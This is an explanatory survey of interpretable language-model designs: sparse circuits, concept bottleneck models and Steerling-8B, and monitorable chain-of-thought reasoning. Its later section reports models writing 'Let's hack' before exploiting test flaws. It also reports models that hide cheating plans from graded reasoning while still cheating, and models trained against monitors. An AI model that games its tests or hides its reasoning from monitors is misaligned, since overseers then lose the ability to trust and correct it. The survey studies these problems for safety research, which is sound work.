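One use of a sparse model is to help explain an existing dense model. The researchers trained a sparse model together with a set of bridges, which translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back at each layer. Training rewarded the pair for making good predictions even when the computation began in one model and finished in the other. A researcher can then find a readable node in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model. When the researchers altered a node that tracks the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark.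 A similar change to a node that predicts a colon at the end of a line had a weaker effect. The researchers picked both nodes by hand and describe the results as preliminary.

Researchers could also build a readable model to study. Gao's forum post announcing the paper gives the main goal as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3 from 2020. It would be far behind current products but might contain patterns of computation that larger models share. The paper reports some evidence that sparse and dense models are alike. The same tokens tend to be easy or hard for both to predict, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random starting points. This shows only that they make similar errors, which could come from different computations.

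The third is to train a sparse model, with bridges to a leading dense model, on a narrow set of important behaviours such as deception or refusal. This would take less computation than covering everything the large model can do, and the results could support an argument that the model is safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, replied to the announcement on the AI Alignment Forum that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals presumably involves much more than two neurons and two attention channels. He asked how the method would scale to it. The paper has no answer yet. According to the paper, complex behaviours would have extremely large circuits that people might need automated help to understand, and some behaviours may have no simple description at all.

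### A small circuit can be the wrong explanation

Pruning tries out many combinations of nodes, and some of them might give the right answers by a route the complete model never takes. Jacob Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, looked for such cases in two-layer models trained on children's stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and the advantage was weaker on the third. But the circuits often misrepresented the models:

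- Drori asked for a circuit that would follow a sentence about a girl with "when" and one about a boy with "is", which makes no sense. Pruning found one with about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version, which chooses between "she" and "he", took about 10.
- In one complete model, an attention head focused on the person's name. In the pruned circuit the same head attended equally to every token, and the circuit compensated by using only channels that were active on names.
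- One node told questions from statements in the pruned circuit but not in the complete model.

A further test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The complete model chose the right pronoun 89% of the time when the two people had opposite genders and 81% when they had the same gender. Drori pruned the model 100 times using only opposite-gender sentences, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits picked the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, so they did well on the sentences used for pruning but failed whenever the genders matched.

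The step that rescales activations before the output may be part of the explanation. A pruned circuit produces smaller activations, so this step enlarges them more, and a few nodes can then have the effect that many had before. When Drori held the rescaling at its original level, the circuits became much larger but did not consistently generalize better.

Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their average values. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, choosing between "he" and "she" took about 100 nodes. Drori also blamed the pruning algorithm and drew no conclusion about whether sparse training itself is worthwhile. One reader proposed a stricter procedure, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which discarded nodes to switch off.

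Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, a test that replaces a node's value with others that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. The problem is not limited to sparse models. Barez and colleagues write that circuits typically account for 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that researchers tend to check more carefully whether an explanation is understandable than whether it is faithful.

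This objection applies less to the bracket circuit, because it correctly predicted mistakes by the complete model, but it is only one circuit for one simple task. Small size alone is poor evidence of understanding, and most of the 20 circuits have not undergone a test as demanding as the one with long lists.

### How many weights can people explain?

Starting from a task reveals only the parts of a model that serve that task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) starts from single weights instead. The researchers removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is a number". To pass the researchers' test, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the effect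 of removing it, and restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25%. They also rejected rules that applied to more than half of the text.

They scored each rule on text that had played no part in writing it, first once and then on ten further samples:

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed one check | Nonzero weights that passed reliably |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
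| Drori's sparse model of stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model of stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The share of weights that could be reliably explained was more than six times as high in Drori's sparse model as in its dense counterpart. Weights with a large effect on the loss were easier to explain, and about a quarter of those in the sparse models had reliable explanations. One neuron responded to numbers, and its nine incoming weights had separate roles, such as handling one-digit, two-digit or three-digit numbers.

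By the same figures, about 85% of the working weights in OpenAI's model had no reliable short description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that most of its parameters are interpretable if the zeros are counted, but the zeros contribute nothing to the model's output. The true share of working weights with a reliable short description could be higher than 15%, because the rules mostly concerned one token or its neighbours and could not express ideas such as "this passage is about a person". However, these rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models remain uninterpreted and calls the project "a very ambitious bet".

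### Cheaper ways to get small circuits

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, looked for similar benefits while keeping most of the weights nonzero. They allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feedforward layer to be active at a time. A language model described what activated a neuron, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to new text. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. For 14 of 15 further predictions by the sparse model, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept at least 95% of the original probability. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

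The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model to reach that loss. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to 35 models and estimated that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss unchanged. This takes far less compute than a multiple in the hundreds, and dense weights suit ordinary GPUs. But the models had only five layers and were trained on simple children's stories, and each neuron still has many connections that someone would have to explain.

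It may also be possible to make a dense model sparse after training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced each table of weights in the smallest GPT-2 with the product of two sparse tables. After some further training, the converted model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, while training from scratch used 2.884 billion, about 140 times as many. The converted model's circuits were necessary for its performance on all four tasks tested. On two of those tasks, removing the circuits of the model trained from scratch hardly harmed its performance, so those circuits were not necessary in the way OpenAI's were.

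This comparison favours conversion less than it seems. Both models kept about a third of their weights, whereas OpenAI's sparsest models kept 1 in 1,000, so neither of the two was close to the range of sparsity in which OpenAI found its clearest circuits. Yan and colleagues have also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, but they replaced only one table in it.

Deleting small weights from a finished model does not seem to be enough to simplify its circuits. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tested this on image-recognition networks and found that the circuits included slightly more of the network's units afterward, despite containing fewer weights. The benefit in OpenAI's models may therefore depend on training the network to work within the constraint.

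However, retraining a model to make it sparse also changes how it works. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained existing models so that their attention heads drew on fewer tokens. In GPT-2, the most important heads in the sparse and original versions overlapped by only about 40 to 50%, so an explanation of the sparse version is at best a partial explanation of the original. This matters less if a developer can release the sparse version instead, which depends on how much usefulness it loses.

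Some models may need no conversion. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model, could almost completely account for its choice between singular and plural verbs. Measuring activations at a different point in each layer made the circuits about 100 times smaller, which was part of the improvement over earlier work. Two hundred neurons, each with thousands of connections, are still much harder to read than OpenAI's circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges, but finding them required no extra training.

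## Models that must predict through named concepts

Training a weight-sparse model produces small circuits, but researchers still have to work out what each part stands for. In another approach, developers first list concepts that people understand, such as "bone spur" or "formal tone", and then train a model to make its predictions from them. The model's concept layer converts its internal numbers into amounts of these concepts. If every prediction depends on that layer alone, the model is a concept bottleneck model.

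### Predicting from a list

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested models of this kind on knee x-rays and bird photographs. One model graded arthritis using 10 concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The other identified 200 bird species using 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape.

Each model works in two stages. A large network looks at the picture and gives every concept a score. A much smaller part then sees only the scores and makes the prediction. In the bird model this second part is a weighted sum. With invented numbers, the case for "crow" might look like this:

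| Concept | Score | Weight for "crow" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Thick beak | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Red breast | 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.3 |

The total is 2.3, and the model picks the species with the highest total. A birdwatcher who sees that the breast is red can change that score to 1. Its contribution becomes −3.0, the total for "crow" falls to −0.4, and the model probably picks another species. When Koh and colleagues simulated corrections like this, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network.

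Training uses two losses. The task loss penalizes wrong final answers, and the concept loss penalizes scores that disagree with human labels. Developers can train the two stages separately, or together on a combined loss:

total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

The number λ sets how closely the scores must match the labels. When λ is zero, the model is an ordinary network, and its concept layer need not correspond to the named concepts.

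On the x-rays, the jointly trained bottleneck model had a slightly lower error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441 on the grading scale). Radiologists use the same ten signs to assign the grade, so the list left out little that mattered. On the birds, the ordinary network got 17.5% wrong, the jointly trained bottleneck 19.9%, and the separately trained one 24.0%. The joint model's λ was only 0.01, so training could adapt the concepts to the task fairly freely. An ordinary network that learned to predict the concepts as a side task, without having to rely on them, had the lowest error, at 16.2%. The concept labels therefore helped, and the bottleneck models lost accuracy because they had to predict from the concepts alone.

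### Why language needs a way around the list

Ten signs may be enough for a model to grade the condition of a knee, but a language model cannot choose the next word from a list of topics alone. If its only information is that a passage concerns shopping and desserts, it cannot determine whether the next word should be "ice" or "the". It also needs information about grammar, spelling, names, facts and the exact wording so far.

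The usual remedy is a side channel, an unlabelled path that carries what the named concepts miss. Gao and colleagues (led by Yutong Gao, not OpenAI's Leo Gao) compare this with other readable designs in their 2026 survey. They rate each one roughly for cost and for its reported performance against opaque models:

| Design | How it works | Cost to train | Cost to run | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
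| Strict concept bottleneck | Predicts only from concept scores | Low | Low | Worse |
| Bottleneck with side channel | Adds an unlabelled path | Low | Low | Similar |
| CB-LLM | Adds a side channel and trains it not to carry the named concepts | High | Low | Similar |
| Concept embeddings | Gives each concept a list of numbers instead of one score | Medium | Low | Similar |
| Codebook features | Builds internal states from a learned list of unnamed patterns | Medium | Low | Worse |
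| Backpack | Adds up several fixed meanings for each word | Medium | High | Worse |
| Monet | Divides layers into very many small, specialized parts | High | Medium | Similar |

These ratings are coarse. For example, the survey gives weight-sparse models a low running cost, although OpenAI's estimate is much higher. Even so, the concept-based designs that match the performance of opaque models all let through information that a plain list of scores would drop. This helps performance, but the named concepts no longer account for the whole prediction.

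### How Steerling-8B works

The largest model of this kind is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs describes in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It has about 8 billion parameters. Steerling is a diffusion language model, so it starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order, instead of always adding the next token. Guide Labs chose this design partly because a concept often spans several words.

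To build the list of concepts, a language model described 44 million short passages of the training text, using about 14 million distinct free-form tags. Software grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates, and a language model named the remaining groups. This produced 33,732 concepts, including "infant feeding nutrition" and "fire behavior and resistance". A smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, then labelled the whole training corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens. Guide Labs' scaling comparison doesn't include the computation for this labelling, which was about 2% of the amount used to train Steerling, on the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token.

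For each token, the main network produces a list of activations, its internal state. Before using this list to score the possible tokens, Steerling divides it into three parts:

internal state = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

- The known part is a weighted sum of the labelled concepts. Each concept has its own direction, a fixed list of numbers that the model learns, and its weight is how active the concept is.
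- The unknown part works the same way, but its concepts have no labels. The model forms them during training, and there are three times as many of them as known concepts.
- The residual is whatever remains after subtracting the other two parts.

The residual is whatever the known and unknown concepts leave out, so the three parts always add up to the original internal state. Unlike the bottleneck of Koh and colleagues, the module blocks no information, so training has to push it into the concepts. One loss compares the known concepts with the labels, another trains the unknown concepts to capture what the known ones miss, and a third discourages the two groups from duplicating each other. Training also deletes random parts of the residual, 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model does not depend on it.

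*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, December 2025) described an earlier, stricter design, with a concept module that had known and unknown concepts but no residual. The three wrote that interpretability behaved like a "fixed tax". When Guide Labs later tested Steerling's design without a residual, the model lost so much ability that Guide Labs kept the residual. The small loss of ability the company now reports is for a model that can bypass its concepts through the residual.

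### Tracing and editing a concept

The last step of the model only multiplies and adds, so the score of each possible token is an exact sum of contributions. The contribution of one concept to one token is

activation of the concept × effect of its direction on that token's score

Suppose a concept about danger has an activation of 0.8, and its direction raises the score of the token "risk" by 1.5 for each unit of activation. The concept then adds 1.2 to the score. If the other concepts add 0.6 and the residual adds 0.4, the total is 2.2. Removing the danger concept lowers the total to 1.0, which makes "risk" about 3.3 times less likely relative to tokens that the concept does not affect. In the final version of Steerling, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to any token, so the full list is short enough to inspect.

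Guide Labs gives the example of a user who asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. For one passage of Steerling's reply, the concepts that contributed most were "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". "Second-Person Address" was also in the top five. The software can also retrieve training passages that resemble the reply, though Guide Labs says these passages did not necessarily cause it.

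Editing a concept was harder than tracing it. To strengthen a concept, the software adds its direction to the internal numbers in the later layers of the network. To suppress one, it subtracts the direction and also lowers the scores of tokens that the concept favours. Simple subtraction had the side effect of raising the scores of tokens that the concept had made less likely. For example, suppressing a concept about publishing made "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. The software now leaves the scores of such tokens unchanged.

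Steerling also responded poorly at first. About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the software pushed them. Guide Labs then had a language model score text for 72 random concepts, with 0 to 2 points each for how clearly the concept appeared and for quality. Editing concepts brought them out better than asking for them in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91), but the text was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). After further training that included practice with edited concepts, a combined score for editing rose from 1.02 to 1.15, just below the 1.16 that prompting had reached on the earlier version.

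A more practical test is whether people can use the concepts to fix mistakes. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tried this on medical errors by overwriting Steerling's concept activations, and tested other methods on an ordinary model. It concludes, as its title states, that such methods cannot correct a model's errors even when its internal representations are nearly perfect. Someone can change an internal number without knowing which change would produce the right answer.

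### Does the cost stay fixed as models grow?

Guide Labs makes two different claims about how much performance models lose by being readable. On its web page, it reports that readable models improve with "the same slope and a small constant gap". In its technical report, it says the concept module shifts the scaling exponents by a small, fixed amount. If the loss exponents differ, no single compute multiple holds at every scale.

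Suppose an ordinary model's loss falls as a power of compute with exponent 0.050, and a readable model's with exponent 0.049. To reach the same loss, the readable model needs compute proportional to the ordinary model's compute raised to the power 0.050/0.049, or about 1.0204. Each thousandfold increase in the ordinary model's compute then raises the ratio of the readable model's compute to the ordinary model's by about 15% (1000^0.0204 ≈ 1.15).

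To measure the exponents, Guide Labs trained four families of models. Two were standard models that predict the next token, with and without the concept module, and two were diffusion models, again with and without it. Each family had four compute budgets, with four to six sizes of model at each. The researchers estimated the lowest loss possible at each budget and fitted a power law through the four results:

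| Family | Loss exponent | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.060 | 0.058–0.062 |
| Next-token with concepts | 0.070 | 0.067–0.072 |
| Diffusion | 0.053 | 0.049–0.057 |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.072 | 0.070–0.074 |

The loss exponent shifts by far more than 0.001, and in the module's favour, since a higher exponent means faster improvement. (The exponents for the best model size also shift, up in one pair and down in the other.) Taken literally, the figures imply that the compute multiple falls by about 63% with every thousandfold increase for next-token models and by about 84% for diffusion models, so readable models would eventually overtake ordinary ones.

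Guide Labs does not believe this, and offers a reasonable explanation. Every model must include the full library of concepts, which takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only about 4% in Steerling. The smallest readable models therefore perform unusually badly, which makes the larger ones seem to improve unusually fast. Steerling's result supports this explanation, because its actual loss was 2.72, while extending the power law to its level of computation predicted 2.25.

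Guide Labs believes a "fixed" penalty would remain once the small models' handicap has faded, but the fits cannot show that the penalty is constant if their slopes are distorted. The fits also do not rule out a slowly growing penalty, because each exponent is uncertain by at least 0.002, twice the difference that would add 15% per thousandfold increase.

The experiment also covers a narrower range of computation than Guide Labs describes. The budgets it lists for the four families run from 6 × 10^18 to 3.1 × 10^20 operations, a factor of about 50 rather than three orders of magnitude. The budgets for models with and without the module overlap only between 10^19 and 10^20. Steerling used 7.6 × 10^22 operations, about 250 times the largest of these budgets, and has no counterpart without the module.

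A second type of fit, which includes a minimum loss, was more accurate and predicted 2.61 for Steerling. Guide Labs reasonably presents this as evidence that developers can plan readable models in advance. But the actual loss was still 4% higher, which corresponds to about 2.3 times the computation on the rough conversion used earlier. An error that large could easily hide a compute multiple of 1.5.

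### Steerling against other models

Guide Labs also compared Steerling with six openly available models of similar size on seven tests of common sense, knowledge, science and mathematics:

| Model | Training computation relative to Steerling | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
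| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

The other models average 57.8, so Steerling is about 11% below them despite using much less computation. This respectable result shows that a concept module does not ruin a model of this size. The company also says that Steerling is ahead of models trained with comparable compute budgets. That is true of Llama 2 and DeepSeek but not of LLaDA, which scored ten points higher with about the same computation as those two. LLaDA is also the closest match to Steerling, because both are diffusion models.

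Steerling's lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes from a single test of school mathematics, on which Steerling scored 44.4, Llama 2 13.1 and DeepSeek 17.4. Steerling had scored only 14.0 before Guide Labs added a final stage of training with much more mathematics and code. On the other six tests it averages 52.9, behind Llama 2 at 54.0 and DeepSeek at 54.6. Differences in training text can therefore outweigh any loss in performance from the concept module.

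A direct test would be to train the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same text without the module. Steerling's main training run took about 161,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is roughly $320,000, which is a lot for a university group but very little for a leading developer.

Such a test is especially important because Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the result. Its report discloses unflattering results, including the failed attempts at steering and a mistake in the training schedule that lowered Steerling's score on a test of general knowledge by about a quarter from its best. But the company designed the model, chose the measures and wrote the conclusions. Outsiders can experiment with Steerling's concepts, but they can't learn from Steerling alone how much the module reduces performance.

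### How much bypasses the named concepts

Guide Labs measures how much of each prediction comes from concepts by adding up the sizes of the contributions from the named concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual. In the finished model, concepts account for 87.6% and the residual for 12.4%. The 87.6% includes the unknown concepts, which nobody has named. The measure doesn't give the share of the named concepts alone, which a person would need to judge how far the labels explain an answer.

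Even a small residual can decide which token the model chooses. Suppose concepts add 5.0 to the scores of both "yes" and "no", while the residual adds 0.5 to "yes" and subtracts 0.5 from "no". Concepts then make up about 91% of each score but don't affect the choice. A better measure would use the difference in score between the most likely tokens.

The company also reports that readability improves with scale. As computation increased, its small models detected concepts better, had less overlap between known and unknown concepts, drew a larger share of each prediction from concepts, and matched concepts more closely to their labels. The trends are noisy, with computation explaining 50% to 73% of the variation. In Steerling, the share from concepts was somewhat lower than the trend predicted (87.6% against 91.9%), but so was the overlap. Ordinary models have no concept module to score this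 way, so these trends do not show that large readable models are easier to understand than small ordinary ones.

All four measures concern the end of the computation. The billions of parameters that determine which concepts become active are as hard to interpret as those of any other model. Guide Labs acknowledges this and promises only answers to specific questions, such as which concepts contributed to a word. The choice of concepts also makes it harder to tell whether a model is being deceptive, because about 33,600 of them describe subject matter and only 8 relate to alignment. A trace can show that an answer drew on "Investing and Capital Markets" without showing whether the advice was honest.

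### Whether the labels mean what they say

A language model named the concepts, so Guide Labs checked the names with people. Nine annotators saw lists of words typical of 100 concepts, without the concepts' names. They found a recognizable idea in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and none in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, annotators then rated several possible names from 1 to 5 without knowing where the names came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from related concepts scored 2.72 or less.

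This is decent evidence that most of the names suit the text they describe, but it does not show that the number inside Steerling means the same thing. To test that, Guide Labs looked at which tokens each concept makes more likely and had a language model rate how well those tokens matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

A concept can also contain information that its name doesn't suggest, a problem known as leakage. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender. The trace would correctly show how much "sports" contributed, but a reader would not know that gender had also influenced the prediction. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) questions the whole family of designs for this reason. Training requires each concept to be predictable from its own part of the internal state, but does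 not stop that part from holding other information.

Training on the final task encourages leakage, because extra information in a concept can improve predictions. To counter this, Guide Labs often replaced the model's concept activations with the human-readable labels during training. It phased this out by the end of training because no labels are available when people use the model.

### A stricter design for insurance claims

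In *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off*, Kenny and Shah (2024) measured the effects of restricting a model more tightly to human concepts. They studied car insurance, where a company has to decide who was at fault in an accident and the law restricts which reasons it may use. They started by having BERT, a 2018 language model that classifies text rather than writing it, sort written accident reports into "liable", "not liable" and "split liability".

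Their readable version works as follows:

1. It divides the report into sentences and turns each into a list of numbers.
2. It compares every sentence with a typical example of each of eight concepts, such as "the insured driver is liable" or "the other driver took no defensive action". The typical example is an average of sentences that people have labelled.
3. The score of a concept is its similarity to the closest sentence.
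4. The model multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up. An expert decided whether each weight should be positive or negative, and training can change only its size.

There is no side channel. Kenny and Shah tried several versions, on the insurance reports and on a public collection of beer reviews. "Concept match" is how often the correct concept responded most strongly to a labelled sentence:

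| Version | Insurance accuracy | Insurance concept match | Beer accuracy | Beer concept match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opaque model | 68.7% | – | 84.2% | – |
| Human concepts, sentences read separately | 60.8% | 45.9% | 77.4% | 44.3% |
| Unlabelled concepts, sentences read separately | 63.3% | 7.3% | 80.1% | 8.8% |
| Human concepts, sentences read in context | 64.5% | 17.3% | 85.1% | 20.4% |

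The version with the best concept match lost 7.9 percentage points on insurance and 6.8 on beer, an average of 7.34. This is the paper's main result, and it looks very different from Guide Labs' small constant gap. Most of the loss arose before the model used human concepts. A model that read sentences separately and learned its own concepts had already lost 5.4 points on insurance and 4.1 on beer. Using human concepts and the expert's weights added another 2.5 and 2.7 points to the loss.

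When the model read sentences in context, it recovered much of the accuracy on insurance and slightly beat the opaque model on beer, but its concepts matched human judgement much less often. (The paper's text credits the beer result to a model without human labels, but its results table lists that model as having them.) Context probably adds information from the rest of the report to each sentence's numbers, which helps the prediction but blurs the concept. Steerling's developers faced a similar choice when they kept the residual.

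The labels were imperfect too. Two firms marked the concepts in 2,000 reports and agreed only 61% of the time, even when overlapping passages counted as agreement. Better labels might have reduced the loss.

Kenny and Shah then tested whether the less accurate model could still help people. Eight professional claims adjusters each judged eight reports. For four of the reports, they were shown the model's prediction and the sentence that most influenced it. With this help, they took an average of 110 seconds per report instead of 123, and their confidence was 6.5 out of 7 instead of 6.4.

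The paper concludes that people benefit from such a model despite its lower accuracy, but the evidence is weak. The 13-second difference is smaller than the 30-second standard error of the time without help. Five adjusters became faster and three slower. The paper reports a statistically significant difference between these two groups, but it grouped the adjusters by whether they had sped up, so a difference was bound to appear. Accuracy could hardly improve, because the adjusters made only one mistake between them.

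The study also compared using the readable model with having no help. An opaque model could also have offered predictions, and they would have been right more often. Testing whether the highlighted sentence makes up for the lost accuracy would require a trial in which some adjusters use the readable model and others use an opaque one.

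## Keeping a model's written reasoning readable

Most leading models already write out their reasoning in a form people can read before they answer. This chain of thought makes models more capable and, unlike a weight-sparse model or a concept layer, requires no change of architecture. But a developer can damage it during training or choose a design that removes it, and it may also fade as models get better at solving problems without writing.

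### Why models reason in writing

A reasoning model learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It writes out its reasoning and an answer, software scores the answer, and training makes reasoning and answers that led to good scores more likely. In the simplest version, the reasoning itself isn't scored. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the activations inside the network, which training also shapes only through the final result. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training would discourage in an answer. For example, some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. A monitor, usually another language model, can read such text and flag it before any harm is done.

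Models also need written reasoning for hard problems. In a transformer, information moves upwards through the layers and can return from a late layer to an early one only when the model writes a token and reads it back. A model with 100 layers can therefore carry out at most 100 layers of successive steps before it writes anything. Once it has written 50 tokens, a chain of steps can pass through about 5,000 layers. The text works as the model's memory for long calculations, and the model normally uses words with their ordinary meanings because it learned from human writing.

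Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model needing to write out its reasoning to solve a problem and a model tending to do so even when it doesn't need to. The tendency also helps a monitor, but it is less dependable. Also, not all dangerous actions require long reasoning, especially once people trust AI systems with important tasks.

### What the text leaves out

The same unreadable network generates every token of the written reasoning, so the text doesn't show how the network produced each word. The reasoning may also omit something that influenced the answer.

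In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had a language model rate written reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same answer). Several leading models did well on both in October 2025. High coverage means that a person could reach the answer from the text, but the model may have reached it another way. The researchers present their method as a measure of how models reason by default, which does not replace tests on models that try to hide something.

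Researchers can limit the uncertainty by measuring how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research did this with 43 sets of test questions in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It found that GPT-5.5, answering immediately, was right half the time on questions that take people about three minutes. This time horizon has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Since GPT-4, the horizon with written reasoning has grown about twice as fast, so models now depend more on writing for their hardest work, even though they can also do more without it. If the yearly doubling continued, the horizon without written reasoning would reach an hour a little over four years after GPT-5.5.

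Outsiders see less of a model's reasoning than its developers do. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of what AI companies let others inspect, OpenAI's customers received summaries of the reasoning as of May 2026. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary, but its Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. Korbak and colleagues don't recommend for or against publishing the reasoning. If a company published all of it, readers could report problems, but the company would be tempted to train the reasoning to look respectable, which would make it less revealing.

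### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

The simplest way to keep a model's reasoning readable is to avoid scoring its content during training. If a model loses points for writing that it plans to cheat, it may stop writing about the plan but still cheat.

Leaving the reasoning ungraded needs no extra computation, but the developer gives up some control. Grading could make the reasoning shorter, and therefore cheaper, or remove offensive passages. If a length penalty could cut the reasoning from 2,000 tokens to 1,000, a developer that didn't use it would pay for twice as much reasoning with every answer. But the penalty might also make the model skip the steps a monitor most needs to see.

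A firm ban on grading a model's reasoning may also make models less safe. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that rewarding good reasoning would make models substantially better behaved. They therefore ask developers to weigh the effect on readability and do not propose an absolute rule.

Training can affect a model's written reasoning even when the developer grades only the answers. The same parameters produce both, so training a model to give pleasant answers can also change how it reasons. People who rate the answers may also see the reasoning and let it influence their ratings. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes another cause, a scoring rule that rewards something other than what the developer wanted.

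Developers can also grade reasoning by accident. OpenAI aims not to grade it during reinforcement learning, but did so for some models, evidently because of an ordinary engineering error. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the effects were unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

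It may be possible to train for readability without punishing particular content. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning

A reader who thinks a model is equally likely to answer yes or no has one bit of uncertainty. If the model's reasoning lets the reader predict the answer with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied about 0.53 bits. The method needs no human labels or monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor.

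Bakker, Anwar and their colleagues tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing through training. One had been trained to shorten its reasoning, another had been trained against a monitor, and the third had been trained on artificial documents. Monitoring improved in all three. In models without this problem, the method made unsafe answers easier to predict. However, the method does not remove the basic limitation of written reasoning, which can predict an answer well without describing the computation that produced it.

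### A smaller model that writes more

Developers can often get the same quality from a large model that reasons briefly or a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model does more of its work in text, which makes it easier to monitor, but it takes more computation. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed accepting this extra computation, which they called a monitorability tax.

The size of the tax depends on how much longer the smaller model has to write. With invented numbers, and again counting two operations per parameter for each token:

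| Model | Parameters | Tokens per answer | Operations per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, brief reasoning | 200 billion | 1,000 | 4 × 10^14 |
| Small, long reasoning | 50 billion | 6,000 | 6 × 10^14 |

The tax here is 50%. It would be zero if the small model needed only 4,000 tokens, and negative if it needed fewer. Training the small model would also cost less.

Customers would notice the delay more than the extra computation. A model writes tokens one after another, so an answer six times as long would take twice the time even if the small model wrote each token three times as fast. On the hardest tasks, the small model may not match the larger model's quality however long it reasons. The tax is therefore lowest on work that does not need the largest model.

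### The legibility tax

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had already measured a drawback of making written solutions easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, they trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics. When they rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose, but the solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. The model had started to solve each problem in several ways. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was right became slower and less accurate as this training went on.

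The alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover played two roles. In the helpful role it tried to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and in the sneaky role it tried to get wrong solutions accepted. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier learned to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and all earlier rounds.
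2. The prover learned to earn higher scores from the verifier in both roles.

The prover's reward depended on how far the verifier's score for a solution was above the average for that problem. A solution that scored 0.8 above average earned 0.8 if it suited the prover's role (correct when helpful, incorrect when sneaky) and lost 0.8 if it didn't. Any solution that scored below average got −1. This rule prioritized being convincing over suiting the role, and it worked better than a rule with the opposite priority.

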